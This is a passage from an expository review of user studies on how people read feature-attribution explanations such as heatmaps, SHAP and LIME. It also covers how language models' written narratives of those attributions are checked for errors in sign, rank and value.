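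Baer and colleagues interpret this pattern as a threshold between 70 and 100 per cent correctness. But at 70 per cent, accuracy was already only 4.4 points above chance. It could hardly have fallen another 10 points unless the heatmaps had led people to choose the wrong class more often than the right one. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally tolerate a drop in correctness from 70 to 55 per cent.

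The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others performed near chance. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 answers right.

People who predicted well didn't always describe the rule correctly. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 16 answers right. Of these, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 described a wrong rule and 2 described none. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the shape under the highlighting without being able to describe it. In the group with 85 per cent correctness, 9 of the 17 people who named the right rule got fewer than 16 answers right. Some of them may not have fully understood the rule, since a passing mention of "peaks" could count as naming it.

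Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their performance. In the group whose heatmaps were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's average accuracy was close to chance. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in that group and mostly not at all in the others. A developer who chooses a chart because users say it is clear could therefore choose one that doesn't help those users.

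Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment doesn't show whether inaccurate heatmaps are worse than none. It also used one simple rule and one kind of error. A real attribution method might highlight several places at once or make the same mistake in every case.

### Reasoning with signed and unsigned attributions

The heatmaps showed where to look but not which class the highlighted part supported. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use the direction of an attribution when they are shown it. The study used three tabular datasets, on income, forest type and wine quality, each with five features. Participants predicted which of two labels a model would give. Some saw no explanation, some saw signed attributions, and some saw unsigned "importance" scores.

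The study calculated importance scores by keeping the attributions that supported the model's prediction and setting the rest to zero, not by taking absolute values. In the running example, if a model labelled the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 "above average", a and b would have scores of 1.1 and 0.5. Feature c would have a score of zero, although its attribution of −1.5 is the largest in size. The study therefore compared complete signed information with a format that left out both the signs and the opposing evidence.

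Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 20 students to think aloud while they made predictions. The researchers identified four strategies:

- *Sensitive-features categorization*: choose a few features that seem to matter in general, and recall earlier cases with similar values.
- *Salient-features categorization*: choose the features with the largest scores in the present case, and recall earlier cases with similar values of those features.
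- *Attribution sum*: decide which label each feature supports, weigh the support by its score, and choose the label with more.
- *Importance categorization*: look for patterns in the scores alone and ignore the feature values.

Everyone who saw signed attributions added them up, often approximately. One student, for example, noted only that there was more blue, the colour for one of the labels. Those who saw importance scores had to work out the direction of each feature's effect from earlier cases, and they used each of the four strategies at times. A few found the scores confusing and went back to looking only at feature values.

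A second study recruited 335 people online. Each person practised with feedback on ten cases in each of two sessions, then predicted further cases with and without an explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Explanation | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions, visible during the test | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Importance scores, visible during the test | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
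| Signed attributions during practice only | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Importance scores during practice only | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| None at any time | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Visible signed attributions helped on all three datasets. They were significantly better than visible importance scores on the forest and wine data, but not on the income data. Much of this advantage probably comes from people reading the answer off the chart. On the forest data, accuracy was 94.7 per cent with signed attributions in view. Without them it was 56.6 per cent, about the same as for people who had never seen an explanation. The forest attributions were SHAP values, which satisfy completeness, while the other two datasets used LIME.

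Significance tests by Bin Rawshan and colleagues give little support to lasting learning from explanations, which they describe as a general trend. Six of these compared people who had practised with an explanation to people who had never seen one, with neither group shown an explanation during the test. Only one of the six differences was significant, for importance scores on the wine data.

The participants had also passed a test on reading the charts, which another 165 people, about a third of those who took it, had failed. People who see an attribution chart at work without being screened this way may understand it less well.

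### A model of how people decide

Asking participants to explain their reasoning in every trial of a large study is impractical, so Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoAX, a computer model that simulates the four strategies, and used it to infer which one each participant had followed.

For the strategies based on similar cases, CoAX stores the practice cases in a simulated memory. When a new case arrives, each stored case gets a weight of

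exp( −αd + A ), where A = −0.5 ln(Δt)

Here d is the distance between the new case and the stored one, α determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Δt is the time since the person saw the stored case. If two stored cases are equally similar to the new one but one is four times as old, the older one gets half the weight of the other. CoAX treats a case as forgotten if its A is below a threshold. The probability of choosing a label is the share of the total weight that belongs to stored cases with that label.

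CoAX computes the attribution sum by counting scores for one label as positive and scores for the other as negative, then converts the sum into a probability. If the signs aren't visible, it estimates them from remembered cases with similar feature values.

When participants could see importance scores, the attribution sum was the best-fitting strategy in 37 to 39 per cent of sessions, depending on the dataset. Sensitive-features categorization, which ignores the scores, fitted best in 22 to 35 per cent, salient-features categorization in 18 to 37 per cent, and importance categorization in 3 to 7 per cent. Random guessing best described 14.2 per cent of participants, whom the researchers left out of the comparison of strategies.

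Among people given importance scores, those who used the attribution sum made the most accurate predictions on all three datasets. On the income and forest data, salient-features categorization came second, importance categorization third and sensitive-features categorization fourth, though many of these differences were not significant. On the wine data, salient-features categorization and importance categorization did worse.

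The average scores of simulated participants correlated with those of real people at 0.988 overall, and at 0.952 for separate strategies on the income data. Such correlations can be high even if the simulation consistently underestimates how well people do. On the income data, for example, real people with no explanation were right 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for simulated ones.

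The next table compares CoAX with the best of three ordinary machine-learning models on a stricter test, predicting individual choices. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the labels people chose, and would be 0.69 for a model that gave both labels equal probability. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalizes each adjustable parameter, and lower is again better.

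| Explanation | CoAX, NLL | Best alternative, NLL | CoAX, BIC | Best alternative, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance scores | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Signed attributions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX always fitted people's choices more closely. But with signed attributions, a small neural network had the better BIC, a score that weighs fit against the number of parameters, so CoAX's closer fit may not justify its additional parameters. The researchers also judged CoAX on the same choices they had fitted it to. They recommend using simulated participants to form hypotheses and real ones to test them.

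### Comparison with a placebo

Any extra chart may make people look at a case more carefully, so comparing an explanation with no explanation may not isolate the effect of the explanation's content. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) controlled for this with a placebo, a chart of random importance scores that looked like a real explanation.

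In one experiment, 796 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each completed ten trials. In each trial, they saw explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both would be used on listings in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

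Some participants saw SHAP values and others saw the placebo. Two other groups saw the importance scores of ridge or lasso regression, simple linear models that many researchers consider easy to interpret. The "dense" version of the data had 19 numeric features, and the "sparse" version added eight more, most of them yes-or-no. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
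|---|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

The placebo contained no information about the models, yet people who saw it chose correctly 60.2 per cent of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked whichever model had the lower displayed error on the listing in front of them, although they were told not to rely on it. That rule would be right in six of the ten sparse trials and five of the ten dense ones, which almost exactly matches the placebo results.

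Compared with the placebo, SHAP improved accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on the sparse data and 3.1 on the dense data. Comparing SHAP's 69.5 per cent accuracy on the sparse data with the 50 per cent expected from guessing would have more than doubled the apparent benefit. The ridge explanations reduced accuracy by 13.5 points on the sparse data, perhaps because they distracted people from the displayed error.

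The study is evidence against assuming that any explanation is better than none. It is weaker evidence about whether people understand attributions, because someone could read every bar correctly and still not know which model would do better in New York.

### Questions about rankings and feature values

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues asked more specific questions about attributions. Their 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science, and each saw explanations from either LIME or SHAP. The model used five features to sort Boston homes into three price classes. In a trial run, people had relied on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

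Participants studied three homes that the model had put in the low-price class, each shown with an explanation. They then answered questions about a new home, such as which two features had the most influence on that class and how the value of F1 affected the class's probability. Each correct answer earned 2 points, each wrong answer lost 1, and "I do not know" scored 0.

People who saw SHAP explanations did significantly worse when the new home was close to the boundary between two classes. In a separate task, participants predicted the model's output about equally well with LIME and SHAP. Their predictions improved when the researchers added counterfactual examples, which show how changing a home would change its class, and explanations of misclassified homes. With these additions, people predicted better with LIME than with SHAP.

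The question about F1 combines the relation between F1's value and its attribution with a claim about the model. From three explained homes, people may infer that a higher F1 goes with a higher attribution, but they generally can't tell how the probability would change if only F1 changed. "I do not know" would sometimes be the best answer, but it gets no credit. The scoring may therefore reward over-interpretation that a "cannot infer" option would detect.

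### When a language model describes the attributions

Many people now receive attributions as prose written by a language model instead of as a chart. The prose may be easier to follow, but it can contain errors that weren't in the table. To detect them, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives (2026)* uses a program that works as follows:

1. Extract each feature's rank, sign and value from the text. The rank is the feature's place in the order of absolute SHAP values, as the text implies it.
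2. Compare these with the original SHAP table and list every mismatch.
3. Look up the correct entries and send instructions for correcting the text.

Suppose a language model describes the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 as follows: "The prediction is slightly above average mainly because a is 1, helped by b being 1 and, to a lesser extent, by c being 0." The SHAP values for a, b and c are +1.1, +0.5 and −1.5, so the check gives these results.

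| Feature | Rank in the text | Correct rank | Sign in the text | Correct sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | + | + | Correct |
| b | 2 | 3 | + | + | Correct |
| c | 3 | 1 | + | − | Correct |

The text gives all three values correctly, but only two of the three signs and none of the ranks. One misplaced feature can make every rank wrong, so a rank score of zero may overstate the error. The wrong sign is more serious here because it reverses the role of c.

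*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives (2026)* compared several language models on these three measures. All of them stated at least 90 per cent of feature values correctly on every dataset. Signs were harder, and the two small models got only 71 to 76 per cent of them right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate on signs and ranks, and GPT-4.1 on values. In 82 per cent of the rank mistakes, the model named the correct top three features in the wrong order.

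Many of the wrong signs were plausible. In a dataset on German borrowers, having no checking account and having a "critical" credit history had favourable SHAP values, but the language models, particularly the smaller ones, sometimes described them as unfavourable. Both sound like reasons to refuse a loan, so a reader who checked the text against common sense would probably accept the error. Comparison with expert knowledge was the most common check among the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed.

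Errors like these can affect some groups more than others. If a feature value that triggers a mistake is more common in one group, that group gets more false explanations, even if the language model treats everyone with that value alike.

*NEURON (2026)*, a system that writes explanations for doctors, uses a different measure called SHAP-mass coverage, which is the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the features the text mentions. Its texts covered 94.2 per cent and scored 0.793 for how well they helped people make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.270 for the SHAP output. Over 30 runs, they mentioned almost the same features each time. But coverage ignores direction. The sentence about a, b and c would score 100 per cent because it mentions all three, and repeating the wrong sign for c in every run would not affect coverage or stability.

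A description can get perfect scores for rank, sign and value and still over-interpret the attributions. A language model could describe the three attributions correctly and then add, "If b were 0, the prediction would be lower." That sentence is false, but it doesn't misstate any rank, sign or value in the table. A fuller check would also extract statements about changed inputs, causes and other cases, and mark each as supported by the table, contradicted by it or impossible to infer from it.

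### Which claims have people been tested on?

Few of these studies test people directly on the three kinds of claim an analyst can make about an attribution table. Most test them on the model's output, which is a step beyond those claims.

| Evidence | What people had to work out | Closest kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Study of over-interpretation | What global feature importance does and doesn't state | Comparison |
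| Baer and colleagues | The output, using the most important part of a curve | Comparison within a case, indirectly |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | The output, using several features' scores | Comparison within a case, indirectly |
| Dinu and colleagues | Which model is more accurate | None of the three |
| Jalali and colleagues | Which features matter most, and how their values matter | Comparison and value-attribution relation |

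The checks on language models test the text the models write, but not what readers conclude from it. They cover comparisons between features, by checking their ranks, and the sign of a single attribution. Checking the description of one prediction can't test a claim about how a feature's attributions change with its value, because that requires many cases.

Readings are the least tested kind of claim. None of these experiments has people judge the average or spread of one feature's attributions over many cases, or the share that are positive. The prototype that checks users' claims against charts handled such a reading about blood pressure, but its small evaluation didn't report accuracy for each kind of claim. Conditions are also largely untested. A useful experiment would test whether people who read that BMI ranks first among patients over 65 wrongly apply that ranking to all patients.

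Value-attribution relations also need better tests. An experiment could show participants the dependence plot of b for the example model and ask whether b's attribution tends to rise with b, and whether raising b always raises the prediction. The correct answer is "true" for the first question and "cannot infer" for the second. Comparing the two scores would separate people who misread the plot from people who read it correctly but conclude too much.

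### Presenting attributions

The strongest evidence on presentation favours signed values for people who need to know which way each feature pushed a prediction. In the CoAX study, signs substantially improved people's predictions on two of the three datasets, and people worked out how to use them without help. The chart should include the average prediction and a label explaining what positive and negative mean, because "+0.5" is ambiguous without both. This evidence doesn't show that signed charts teach people how the model works, so people who have to anticipate its behaviour on new cases also need to see its predictions for changed inputs. Jalali and colleagues found that such counterfactual examples help, which supports adding them.

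There is less direct evidence for matching the chart to the claim, although some charts lack the information a claim needs. Participants in the study by Jalali and colleagues also complained that the scale changed from one chart to the next, so charts that people will compare should share a scale. If a language model supplies a description, the signed numbers should stay next to it so that readers can catch a reversed sign.

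An explanation should also state what it doesn't show, since people tend to fill in the gaps themselves. For b in the running example, a note might read: "This attribution compares the prediction with the average over all eight cases. It does not show what the prediction would be if b were 0." Günther and colleagues' Explanation Cards include such statements but still need testing with users. An experiment could show the same chart to two randomly assigned groups, add the note for only one of them, and ask both to mark claims as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Some of the claims should be ones the chart supports, because a note that made people answer "cannot infer" to everything would reduce over-interpretation without improving understanding.
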